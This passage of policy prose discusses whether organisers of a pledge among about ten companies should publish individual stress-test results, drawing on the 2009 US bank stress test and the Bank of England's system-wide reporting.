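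The American test of 2009 shows that publication can also have the opposite effect. Investors were already afraid of all 19 banks, and they learned from the results that nine needed no more capital and how much the other ten needed. It helped that the ten had a deadline and somewhere to get the money. If supervisors had published the same shortfall with no way to fill it, depositors might have run on those ten banks.

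The organisers of a pledge can therefore look for a remedy before publishing. Until then, they could report how the whole group reacted without grading individual companies, as the Bank of England did for the financial system, and tell each company privately where it is weak. The drawback of secrecy is that companies can't be reassured by a rival's steadiness if they never hear about it. With only ten signatories, secrecy may not last long anyway, since each could probably guess which companies an anonymous report was describing.
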